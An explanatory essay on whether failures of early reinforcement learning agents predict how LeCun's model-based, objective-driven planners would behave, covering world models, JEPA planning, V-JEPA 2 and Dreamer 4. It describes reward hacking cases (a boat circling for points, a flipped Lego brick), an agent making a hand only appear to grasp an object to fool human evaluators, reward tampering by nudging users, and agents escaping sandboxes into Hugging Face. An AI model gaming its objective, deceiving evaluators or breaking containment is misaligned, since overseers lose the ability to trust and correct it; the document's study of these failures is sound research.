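# Do the failures of early deep reinforcement learning agents predict how model-based, objective-driven AI would behave?

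## What is the question, and why did it arise?

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, using the game's score as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent outscored human players without finishing the race.

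The method behind that agent, deep reinforcement learning, trains a neural network by trial and error to collect reward. Researchers recorded many failures like the boat's before large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, came to dominate AI. Some researchers now expect the field to shift again, to systems that use a learned model of the world to predict the results of their actions and choose the actions that best satisfy an explicit objective. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, is the best-known advocate of this design and calls such systems objective-driven. Do the failures of the older agents predict how objective-driven systems would behave?

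### Reinforcement learning in outline

A reinforcement learning agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step, the environment is in some state (where the boat is, which targets are showing), and the agent takes an action (steer left, accelerate) and then receives a numerical reward. *CoinRun* (2023), a study of an agent in the platform game of that name, writes the reward as a function R: S × A → ℝ, which assigns a real number to each state-action pair. A transition function T gives the probability of each possible next state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and in deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes it.

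The agent does not try to maximise the next reward alone. It maximises the return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counted for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast future rewards lose weight, and changing it can change which behavior is best. Suppose a game gives 50 points for crossing a finish line, which ends the game, and 1 point per step for driving in circles, which can go on forever. Circling forever has a return of 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, that comes to 10 points, and an agent right in front of the line does best to cross it. If γ is 0.99, circling is worth 100 points, and the same agent does best never to finish, even though the designer wanted a race, because the return is calculated only from the points.

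Training starts from roughly random behaviour. The agent tries actions, and over many rounds of play the learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions which led to a higher return become more likely. Nobody shows the agent the right action, so it can find strategies that its designers did not know. This makes the method attractive, but it also means the agent can learn strategies they do not want.

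### With and without a model of the world

A model-free agent learns which actions lead to reward without learning to predict what those actions will do. It is like a commuter who turns left at the bakery every morning because that has always got her to work on time. A model-based agent learns to predict the consequences of its actions and uses the predictions to choose what to do, or to train on imagined experience. A commuter does something similar when she hears that the bridge is closed, pictures the map and works out a route she has never driven.

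The component that makes predictions is the world model. As LeCun described it in an April 2026 lecture, reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), a world model takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state. In the notation above, it is a learned estimate of T. It does not specify which states are desirable. R, or whatever cost or objective replaces it, does that, so a model-based agent can have an accurate world model and a bad objective. Most of the agents in the older record were model-free, which is one reason to doubt that their failures predict how model-based agents would behave.

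### A flawed reward and a wrongly learned goal

The boat's behaviour is an example of specification gaming, which many researchers also call reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their everyday example is a student who gets good marks for homework by copying another student's answers. The fault lies in the reward, because the marks were supposed to track learning and did not.

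A learner can also pick up the wrong goal when the reward is right. Parents praise a toddler for putting toys in the toy box, which always stands under the window. One day they move the box, and the toddler carries the toys across the room and lines them up under the window. The parents had praised the right thing, but "in the box" and "under the window" had always gone together, and the child learned the wrong one. In machine learning terms, the place under the window was a proxy, something that matches the intended goal in training but may not match it elsewhere. Moving the box was a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those that come later.

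*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) named this failure and distinguished it from incompetence. An agent in unfamiliar surroundings may be unable to act competently, but under goal misgeneralization it keeps its skills. For example, it still avoids obstacles but navigates to the wrong place. *CoinRun* describes the same idea using two reward functions, the intended objective R, which the designer used, and the behavioural objective R′, which the agent acts as if it were maximising both in training and afterwards. Both call for the same behaviour in training, so observing the agent there cannot distinguish them.

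A later definition, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), also requires that the system be capable of reaching the intended goal in the new setting. It applies to any learning framework, whereas the earlier definition applied only to reinforcement learning. This wider scope matters here because a planner that learned its cost function from data could meet the definition just as a game-playing agent could, although the definition does not show that any such planner will.

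Flawed rewards and wrongly learned goals need different repairs. Specifying the reward better helps with the first problem, but an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is perfectly specified. Preventing that also requires varying the training environment, so that pursuing the wrong goal no longer earns the reward.

### Why the older evidence matters again

The question is of interest now because of a claim about language models. In a February 2023 thread, *On the highway towards Human-Level AI, Large Language Model is an off-ramp*, LeCun (2023) argued that systems which only predict the next word can neither plan nor reason. By April 2024 his wording was stronger, and The Next Web (2024) quoted him calling a language model "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end" on the path to human-level intelligence. He has kept this view. In the Brown lecture he called the industry's bet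 that language models will reach that level "complete BS", and in July 2026 he told a Paris audience that they are useful but will not lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

Part of his case is that text contains little information compared with what a young child sees. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports his estimate in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. Training a large model takes 20 to 30 trillion tokens (a token is roughly a word) at about three bytes each, which is on the order of 100 terabytes and nearly all the text publicly available online. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours and receives about two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, which also comes to roughly 100 terabytes. The comparison counts raw bytes and ignores how much of either stream is redundant, so it is better as an illustration than as a proof. He also told the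 Brown audience that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without such predictions might be dangerous.

Anyone who accepts the claim has a reason to discount the large share of recent evidence about AI risk that comes from language models. LeCun drew that conclusion in 2023. *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'* (Kahn, 2023) quotes him on people who regard language models as unsafe: "They are right. It's not. But it's also not the future." This objection does not apply to evidence from agents that were not language models. The game-playing and robotic agents of the 2010s acted in an environment and pursued a numerical objective that somebody had specified. In both respects, they resemble an objective-driven system more than a chatbot does.

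Even on LeCun's view, though, evidence about language models would keep some relevance. He clarified in the off-ramp thread that transformers (the type of network behind language models) with self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns by predicting missing parts of its data, are "clearly a component of the solution" within a larger system that plans. He also told Kahn that discussing the safety of advanced AI today is like asking people in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet, which nobody had yet invented. If that is right, early reinforcement learning agents, such as the one that steered a boat in a video game, are no better a guide than chatbots. Their failures are stronger evidence only if the new systems share something with them that affects how they fail.

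The question matters even to people who don't believe that language models are a dead end. LeCun acknowledged in June 2026 that better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way", according to Observer. By then his company AMI Labs, which builds world models, had raised $1.03 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation and was aiming at industrial control, robotics and health care. Such systems may well be used alongside language models.

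### Three candidate answers

One possible answer is that the failures come from optimisation in general. Any process that searches hard for a high score will find ways to score well without doing what was intended. Krakovna and colleagues lean towards this view when they attribute specification gaming to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. They add that a stronger algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so correct specification matters more as algorithms improve. Alongside the boat, *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* cites an example from outside reinforcement learning, an electronic circuit designed by an evolutionary search that picked up radio signals from nearby computers when it was meant to generate its own. If this answer is right, a planner that minimises explicit costs inherits the problem, and the problem gets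 worse as the planner improves.

Another possible explanation is that the failures are specific to model-free reinforcement learning. An agent that never predicts consequences cannot detect that it is about to do something absurd, and it learns only habits that were rewarded in training. If so, the remedy is to give the system a world model and an explicit objective, as LeCun's remark about the danger of acting without prediction suggests. But a world model adds foresight without changing the objective. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with a learned transition model and a learned reward model. Improving the transition model would probably make the policy more competent in new conditions. If the reward model is systematically biased, however, the same improvement could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the policy would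 plan more competently towards the wrong goal. Although this is an argument rather than an experimental result, it means that anyone who blames model-free learning has to explain which failures a world model would remove, and how.

The failures may also mostly reflect small and badly built experiments. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that the CoastRunners score would reflect progress in the race, and they might have foreseen the problem if they had thought a little more about where the targets lay. Other agents exploited simulator bugs that have no counterpart in the real world. LeCun has recently reasoned in a similar way about language-model agents. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about the incident of July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He blamed "leaky and horribly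 designed" sandboxes, the enclosures meant to contain the agents, and said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." His description is nearly a definition of specification gaming, and it places the fault with the engineers but leaves open whether engineers can reliably avoid it. Krakovna and colleagues had already replied to the point about simulators, arguing that the bug matters less than the designer's false assumption and that designers of real systems make false assumptions too.

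Each of these answers can be right about some of the failures. A flawed reward might cause problems for any optimiser, some wrongly learned goals might arise only in model-free training, and a fair number of the simulator tricks may only reflect bugs in the simulator. The most direct test is to see which failures persist in agents that already plan with learned models.

### What "predict" could mean

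In the weakest sense, the failures of early deep reinforcement learning agents predict that some objective-driven systems will at some point score well on their objective while missing its purpose. People disagree about this less than the public quarrel suggests. LeCun wants to hard-wire objectives and guardrails into such systems, but the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網 reports in *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM* that he concedes a cost function may be badly designed and a world model inaccurate. He maintains that engineers can debug and verify such failures, unlike those of language models.

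The older record is poor evidence for a stronger reading, that the failures will be frequent. By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming, from existing lists and from other researchers, and they called such behaviour common. Their collection shows how many forms the failure takes, but it can't show how common the failure is because it doesn't count the agents that did what their designers wanted.

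How much harm a failure does depends as much on where a system operates as on how it works. OpenAI called the circling boat "harmless and amusing" in a video game but worried about the same behaviour elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* argues that competent pursuit of a wrong goal might be more dangerous than incompetence, since the agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

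LeCun and his critics disagree most about the last reading, that the failures will be hard to correct. The boat is weak evidence for the critics' view, since OpenAI thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. But anyone watching the screen could see that the boat was misbehaving, and such feedback works only where people can recognise a bad outcome in time to object to it.

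## How would a model-based, objective-driven system choose its actions?

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) is a position paper that describes how an objective-driven system would work. LeCun credits almost all of its ideas to other researchers and proposes a way to fit them together. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides for his lecture at Brown, still presents the design as his long-term vision and adds explicit guardrail costs to the diagrams.

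### The modules

Suppose a household robot has to carry a mug of tea from the kitchen counter to a table three metres away, and a dog is lying beside the direct path. The robot's perception module turns camera images and other sensor readings into an estimate of the current state of the world, including the positions of the robot, the mug, the table and the dog. The estimate can leave out most of what the sensors record, such as the pattern of the floor tiles, because it doesn't matter to the task.

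The world model then predicts the result of a possible action, such as rolling one metre forward. LeCun wants it to learn largely from video, and he considers designing and training such models the main obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades. He prefers a type called the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder network compresses each observation into a list of numbers called a representation, and a predictor network estimates the next representation from the current one. Unlike a video generator, which must predict every pixel of the next image, a JEPA can ignore details that are irrelevant or unpredictable. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of driving, which doesn't require predicting the position of each leaf on the roadside trees.

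Some unpredictable things do matter. The dog may stay or get up, so the world model must be able to produce several futures for the same action. LeCun adds an input called a latent variable, each value of which gives a different plausible next state. The planner can then search for actions with a low average cost across these futures, or for actions whose cost is low on average and also varies little. With two possibilities at every step, there are already 1,024 futures after ten steps, so a planner can examine only some of them.

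The cost module determines which of these futures the robot should bring about. It assigns each state a single number, which LeCun calls the energy, and the agent acts to keep that number low. Engineers write one part of the module, the intrinsic cost, and training never changes it. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms for excessive force, dangerous heat and a low battery, and social terms such as a low cost when people nearby are happy. He argues that the intrinsic cost must be immutable to prevent an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviour. He does not explain how to write such terms in code. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes regards this as an open technical problem.

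The critic, the trainable part of the cost module, estimates how much intrinsic cost will follow from a given state. Suppose the robot sets the mug down at the very edge of the table. Nothing bad has happened yet, but someone may knock it off ten minutes later, long after the end of any plan that the robot has simulated. To learn about such delayed effects, the critic uses a short-term memory, which stores past states together with their intrinsic costs. In the simplest version, training takes the state at some time τ and the intrinsic cost at a later time τ + δ, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error between its estimate and that later cost:

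‖IC(s at time τ + δ) − TC(s at time τ)‖²

Here IC is the intrinsic cost and TC (for "trainable cost") is the critic's output. LeCun notes that some reinforcement learning methods train their critics in a similar way. The total cost of a state is a weighted sum of hard-wired and learned terms:

C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + …

The objective of an objective-driven system is therefore partly learned. LeCun also allows for critic terms that a system learns by watching experts and inferring what they seem to be optimising. His proposal thus permits a planner that learns its cost function from data, and the broader definition of goal misgeneralization could cover such a planner.

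A module called the configurator adjusts perception and the world model for each task. It also sets the weights u and v, so the balance between the intrinsic cost terms can change even though the terms themselves are fixed. A guardrail term with a weight near zero would have almost no influence on a plan. LeCun warns that complex adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the agent's basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". He would reserve the more flexible adjustments for the critic. He calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal and doesn't settle how it would learn to divide a task into subgoals.

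The last module, the actor, proposes sequences of actions and revises them until their predicted cost is low.

### The planning problem

Let ŝ₀ be the present state and Pred the world model. The planner looks for the T actions that solve

minimise over a₁, …, a_T: Σ [C_task(ŝₜ) + C_guard(ŝₜ)], summed over t = 1, …, T

where ŝₜ = Pred(ŝₜ₋₁, aₜ)

The hats mark predicted states. C_task measures how far a state is from completing the task, and C_guard adds up the guardrail costs. In LeCun's 2026 diagrams, the guardrail costs apply to every predicted state, but the task cost applies only to the last one. This is the same formula with the earlier task costs set to zero.

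In the kitchen, let the task cost be the remaining distance to the table in metres, and let the guardrail cost be 10 for any state in which the robot is within half a metre of a person or an animal. The robot moves up to one metre per step and plans three steps ahead. The actor first considers the direct route. The world model predicts that the three steps will leave the robot 2, 1 and 0 metres from the table, and that the second will take it too close to the dog, so the total cost is 2 + 1 + 0 + 10 = 13. Standing still has a total cost of 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. A detour that avoids the dog leaves the robot 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 metres from the table. The actor chooses the detour because its total cost, 4.5, is the lowest of the three.

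The robot carries out only the first step of the detour. Its cameras then record the new situation, the memory stores the state and its cost, and planning starts again from there. If the dog has got up and walked into the robot's way, the next plan can allow for that. Control engineers call this model predictive control, and LeCun traces its use of predictive models back to the 1950s. In the classical version, engineers supply the model and the cost function, whereas LeCun's system learns the model and part of the cost.

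The result depends on the size of the guardrail cost. If it were 1 instead of 10, the direct route would have a total cost of 4, and the robot would brush past the dog. LeCun's slides describe guardrails both as costs and as constraints, and the two can lead to different plans. A planner can accept a cost in exchange for a benefit, but it has to reject any plan that violates a constraint. Either way, it checks predicted states against the guardrail, so the check can fail if the prediction is wrong.

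LeCun assumes that all the modules are differentiable, so the actor can calculate how a small change in any action would change the total cost, then adjust the actions to lower it. This works badly where the cost jumps, as it does at the half-metre limit around the dog. In such cases the actor can instead test many candidate plans and compare them.

Longer tasks need plans at several levels. In his slides, LeCun uses the example of a trip from his New York office to Paris. The top level minimises the distance to Paris and produces the subgoal of reaching the airport. The level below minimises the distance to the airport, which requires going down to the street and finding a taxi. In 2022 he described hierarchical planning as largely unsolved.

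Planning is also slow, so LeCun includes a faster, reactive mode, which he compares to "System 1", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for quick, automatic thinking. The system first plans its way through a task, then trains a policy network to reproduce the planner's actions. In reactive mode, the robot acts directly on the policy's output without using the world model or the cost module, so the guardrails affect its behaviour only through the plans that the policy learned to imitate. A mature objective-driven system would therefore contain a learned policy, as the older agents did, and could act on it in situations that its training plans never covered.

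### How much reinforcement learning?

LeCun's objective resembles a reinforcement learner's return, since a cost is a reward with the sign reversed and both kinds of agent optimise a sum of these values over time. But in most reinforcement learning, as LeCun points out, the reward is an unknown function of the environment, and the agent has to act to find out its value. In his design the intrinsic cost is a known function inside the system, so the planner can apply it to states that have not happened yet. He therefore considers his proposal closer to optimal control than to reinforcement learning.

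He also thinks that reward carries too little information to teach a system much. In slides for a talk in April 2022, LeCun (2022) estimated that pure reinforcement learning supplies a few bits of information for some samples, whereas self-supervised prediction supplies millions of bits for each one. By 2026 he was advising fellow researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of model predictive control. He would still use reinforcement learning to correct the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't lead to the predicted outcome. In the kitchen example, this might happen if the tea spilled after the world model had predicted that the mug would stay level.

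Other researchers have built or proposed model-based agents that rely much more on reinforcement learning. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. Its learned model predicts the next reward, the value of a position (the return to expect from it) and the moves worth considering, without trying to reproduce the board or the screen. Before each move, MuZero uses these predictions to search a tree of possible continuations. Like LeCun's planner, it searches at run time, but it learns its values by reinforcement learning from games it has played.

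The agents in DeepMind's Dreamer line use the world model mainly for practice. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents the fourth version, which is trained in three phases. First, the world model learns to predict video of people playing Minecraft. Next, the system learns to imitate the players' actions and to predict rewards, which the researchers derive from events logged in the recordings, such as obtaining an item. Then a policy practises inside the world model, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to collect more of the predicted reward. A penalty keeps the policy close to the human behaviour it started from. In the real game, the policy picks each action directly, without comparing plans.

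In one respect, Dreamer 4 is therefore closer to the older agents than a planner is. Its reward shapes the policy only during training, as with the agent that learned to circle in CoastRunners, whereas a planner of LeCun's kind evaluates its costs whenever it plans. Yet the Dreamer line gives some support to his view that agents learn more from prediction than from reward. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced Dreamer 3, reports, from experiments that switched off different learning signals in turn, that the agent relied mostly on the world model's unsupervised objective, which does not use reward.

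Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, give reinforcement learning the central role and expect agents to reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from experience instead of from human data. Silver had earlier co-written a paper arguing that reward is enough to produce intelligence, a claim LeCun disputed in his 2022 proposal. According to TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, Silver and Sutton date the new era from AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned mathematics through reinforcement learning by continually interacting with a formal proof system.

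Silver and Sutton's agents would learn from "grounded" rewards, signals that arise from the environment. These can include people's reports. *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) mentions a user who tells an assistant whether a cake tasted good or how painful a headache is. The agents would also have world models. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* describes them as using data from the world to develop these models and check their reasoning. Silver and Sutton thus share LeCun's interest in prediction but disagree with him about what should drive learning.

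| Design | What it learns | What people fix by hand | What it searches at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's proposal | Perception, world model, critic and a fast policy | Intrinsic cost terms, including guardrails | Sequences of actions, except when the fast policy acts |
| MuZero | A model that predicts rewards, values and promising moves | The game's reward and the search procedure | A tree of possible moves |
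| Dreamer 4 | World model, reward model, value estimates and a policy | The tasks, their order and the events that earn reward | Nothing: the policy acts directly |
| "Era of Experience" agents | Behaviour and a world model, from continuing experience | The kinds of signal that serve as reward | Lines of reasoning, with no single method prescribed |

These designs could fail in different ways. Engineers can inspect a hard-wired cost term in a way that they can't inspect a learned reward model or policy. Evidence about one design therefore applies to another only if both share the part that failed.

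### What exists so far

A Meta team that included LeCun has tested planning with a JEPA on real robot arms. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a predictor on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm, with no rewards and no labels showing which attempts had succeeded. To set a task, an operator supplies a picture of the desired result. The planner looks for actions that minimise

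E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

where s is the position of the arm and gripper, z is the representation of the current camera image, P is the predicted representation after T actions, and z_goal is the representation of the goal picture. The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. The planner samples hundreds of candidate actions, keeps the best ones, samples again around them and repeats the process. The robot executes the first action and then plans afresh.

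Replanning matters because the predictions are imprecise. In one reaching task, the energy was lowest for a movement about half as long as the correct one. The arm could still reach the goal because each new plan started from where it had actually stopped. In three reaching tasks, it came within 4 centimetres of the goal.

The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. Averaged over both laboratories, it grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, which the team had trained to imitate recorded demonstrations, succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 0% with the box on grasping, and 15% and 10% on picking up and placing. The exact rates are uncertain with so few trials, but the gap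 is large on most of these tasks.

The planner was also faster, taking 16 seconds to choose an action compared with four minutes for one built on Cosmos, a model that generates video. Both planners looked only one action ahead in that comparison. For picking up and placing objects, people supplied two intermediate pictures as well as the final one, and the system switched between them after a fixed number of steps. The configurator is supposed to do this work in LeCun's architecture. The researchers also chose the camera position by trial and error, and they limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were rare in the training data. Assran and colleagues say longer plans are difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

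The experiment is evidence that a learned world model can support planning in unfamiliar rooms. But the robot's energy function contained only the distance to the goal picture, with no guardrail term or critic, so the experiment did not test the parts of the architecture that LeCun relies on for safety.

His 2026 slides present other planners of the same family. DINO-WM, from 2024, also chooses actions that bring the predicted final state close to a target state, using representations from DINOv2, an existing image network. The more recent LeWorldModel trains a JEPA with a method meant to prevent "collapse", in which the encoder gives every image the same representation. The prediction error would then fall to zero although the model had learned nothing about the world. Researchers have to add a training term or mechanism to prevent this. Collapse resembles specification gaming in that a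 system can meet the stated objective and miss its purpose, although it arises in training a model and not in an agent's behaviour.

Dreamer 4 has attempted much longer tasks, though in a video game. One was to obtain a diamond in Minecraft, which takes experienced human players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play, without playing the game itself during training. In 1,000 one-hour test episodes, it made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of cases, an iron pickaxe in 29%, and obtained diamonds in 0.7%. Hafner and colleagues report that no earlier agent had obtained a diamond by learning from recordings alone. Dreamer 3 had already collected diamonds without any human data, but it learned by playing the game for up to 100 million steps.

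The researchers tested Dreamer 4's world model separately by having a person play inside it. The person completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 for the best earlier model they tested. But the model's predictions draw on only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed without cause. The agent also depended on a hand-written sequence of subtasks to reach the diamond, so here too people did the high-level planning.

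LeCun's company AMI Labs is trying to close this gap. According to Observer, the company's March 2026 funding round was the largest seed round in European startup history, and its investors included Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and Eric Schmidt. LeCun is executive chairman, and Alex LeBrun, a former head of engineering at Meta's AI research laboratory, is chief executive. The company's first partner is Nabla, a health care company that LeBrun co-founded.

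The company aims to do much more than move cups. LeCun says it wants to build systems that can understand any environment, remember what has happened, plan complex actions at several levels and accomplish new tasks without prior training, and that are "controllable and safe". One of his examples is an Airbus A380, whose 25,000 sensors could supply the data for a predictive model of the whole aircraft. In his 2022 paper, he warned that making the full architecture work on non-trivial tasks would probably take many years. At the VivaTech conference in June 2026, he said it was still "not going to happen next year."

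## What did agents do when their reward was badly specified?

Nobody has yet built a complete objective-driven system, so most of the evidence about flawed objectives comes from older, model-free agents. In the best-known cases, which date from 2016 to 2019, agents exploited the reward formula, the people judging their behaviour or the simulator they trained in.

### Loopholes in the reward formula

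OpenAI included the boat-racing game CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the others, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI reports that the agent, which drove in circles, scored on average 20% more than human players, even though it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and drove the wrong way. Its score was higher than any boat could have achieved by completing the course normally.

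Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as a case of reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping makes learning easier, but it can change which behaviour earns the most. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a form that avoids this, in which the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, called the potential, is a fixed number attached to each state. Suppose Φ is the boat's position along the course in metres, and ignore the discount factor γ. A boat that moves ten metres forward gains 10 points and loses them again when it drifts back, so a full circle earns nothing. The CoastRunners targets don't work this way. They reappear, so the boat can return to the same spot with more points each time.

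A simulated robot arm exploited a different loophole. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) tried to train the arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. The obvious reward, one point for a finished stack and nothing otherwise, taught the agent nothing useful because an arm that moves at random almost never stacks two bricks. So they added smaller rewards for reaching the brick and for grasping it. They counted the brick as grasped when it was high enough above the table, reasoning that it could be that high only if the arm was holding it.

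According to Krakovna and colleagues, one draft of this reward used the wrong reference point on the brick, its bottom face. The agent flipped the brick over, which left the bottom face on top, and collected the reward without lifting anything. They note that a fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. A designer can easily forget one of these conditions.

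Popov and colleagues ran into two more failures while designing the reward. In one, the agent grasped the brick in a way that made it unsuitable for stacking. In the other, it held on to the brick and never stacked it, because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. After they corrected these mistakes and added a reward that rose smoothly as the arm approached each target, the agent learned the whole task. This supports LeCun's claim that engineers can debug a bad objective, at least when they can watch the result and recognise it as wrong.

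The case also suggests that planning may have an advantage. The researchers needed intermediate rewards because their agent explored at random, and each one was another chance for them to make a mistake. A planner can compare imagined action sequences, so it might need fewer intermediate rewards. So far the advantage is limited, since the robot arm in V-JEPA 2 still needed people to supply pictures of intermediate steps before it could pick up an object and place it.

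### Fooling the human evaluator

If people find it hard to write a reward formula, they can instead judge behaviour and let a neural network learn the reward from their judgments. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A network called the reward predictor assigned a reward r̂ to each moment of a clip. Its training assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward more often, according to the formula

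P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σr̂₁) / (exp(Σr̂₁) + exp(Σr̂₂))

Two clips with equal total predicted reward are each 50% likely to be preferred. If the first clip's total is higher by 1, its chance rises to about 73%. The agent then learned by ordinary reinforcement learning to collect the predicted reward. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

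In another task, the agent was supposed to grasp an object with a robotic hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how the agent moved the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The evaluators could not judge depth from the video, so the learned reward tracked how a grasp looked from one angle. The agent could learn this without any notion of deceiving people, because training strengthens whatever behaviour people prefer on the screen. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

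A planner that judges success by appearance could have the same weakness. The V-JEPA 2 planner compares its predictions with a goal image, so in principle it could choose actions that only make the scene look right to the camera.

### Exploiting the simulator

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained simulated hiders and seekers to play hide-and-seek against each other in a space with movable boxes and ramps. The agents received no reward for using these objects and learned to use them only because it helped them beat the other team. After about 25 million rounds, the hiders were rearranging their surroundings to make shelters. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to push ramps into place and climb over obstacles to get into the shelters.

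The seekers later used a ramp to climb on top of a box and then "surfed" the box to the hiders' shelter. The simulator let an agent move a box while standing on it, which a person can't do with a real box and which the researchers presumably hadn't intended. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) mentions that the hiders also exploited a gap in the rules, learning to run away from the seekers forever when there was no penalty for leaving the play area.

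It's debatable whether box surfing counts as specification gaming, because the seekers were supposed to find the hiders, and they did. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped Lego brick at one end and, at the other, Move 37, which surprised human experts and helped DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Krakovna and colleagues say they have no objective way to distinguish the two kinds of solution. Box surfing does no harm if the aim is to study competition between agents, but it would be useless as training for a real robot.

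Similarly, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. A world model is a kind of learned simulator, and a planner might exploit its errors in a similar way.

### How cases entered the DeepMind collection

By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind had collected about 60 cases. Each was included because somebody noticed it and thought it worth reporting, so the collection favours striking failures over dull ones. It is more useful as a guide to what causes failures than to how common they are.

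Some designers chose a poor shaping reward, as in CoastRunners. Others left a condition out of their description of the final outcome, as in the Lego task. When people supplied the feedback, they could misjudge what they saw, or the reward predictor could generalise poorly from their judgments. In other cases, agents exploited simulator bugs.

Krakovna and colleagues also discuss reward tampering, a failure that a closed simulator usually rules out. A reward function is stored on a computer or exists as preferences in people's heads, and an agent acting in the real world might be able to change either. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a navigation system meant to satisfy its users, which could nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach instead of giving them good directions. LeCun's rule that training must never alter the intrinsic cost addresses part of this problem,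 but it would not stop a system from influencing the people whose reactions a cost term measures.

### Do more capable agents exploit a flawed reward more?

Pan and colleagues used four simulated environments to test whether the problem grows as agents improve, which individual cases can't settle. In the first, the agent controlled a few cars among simulated human drivers. In the second, it tightened or loosened social distancing rules during a COVID-19 outbreak in a population based on Austin, Texas. In the third, it played Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river. In the fourth, it gave insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

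For each environment, the researchers defined a "true" reward that represented what the designer wanted, and one or more flawed proxies for it. They trained agents on the proxy and measured the true reward separately. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some replaced one consideration with another, and one measured the right thing in too small an area. To vary capability, the researchers mainly changed the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment.

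| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? | Was there a sudden transition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed used in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No | No |
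| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
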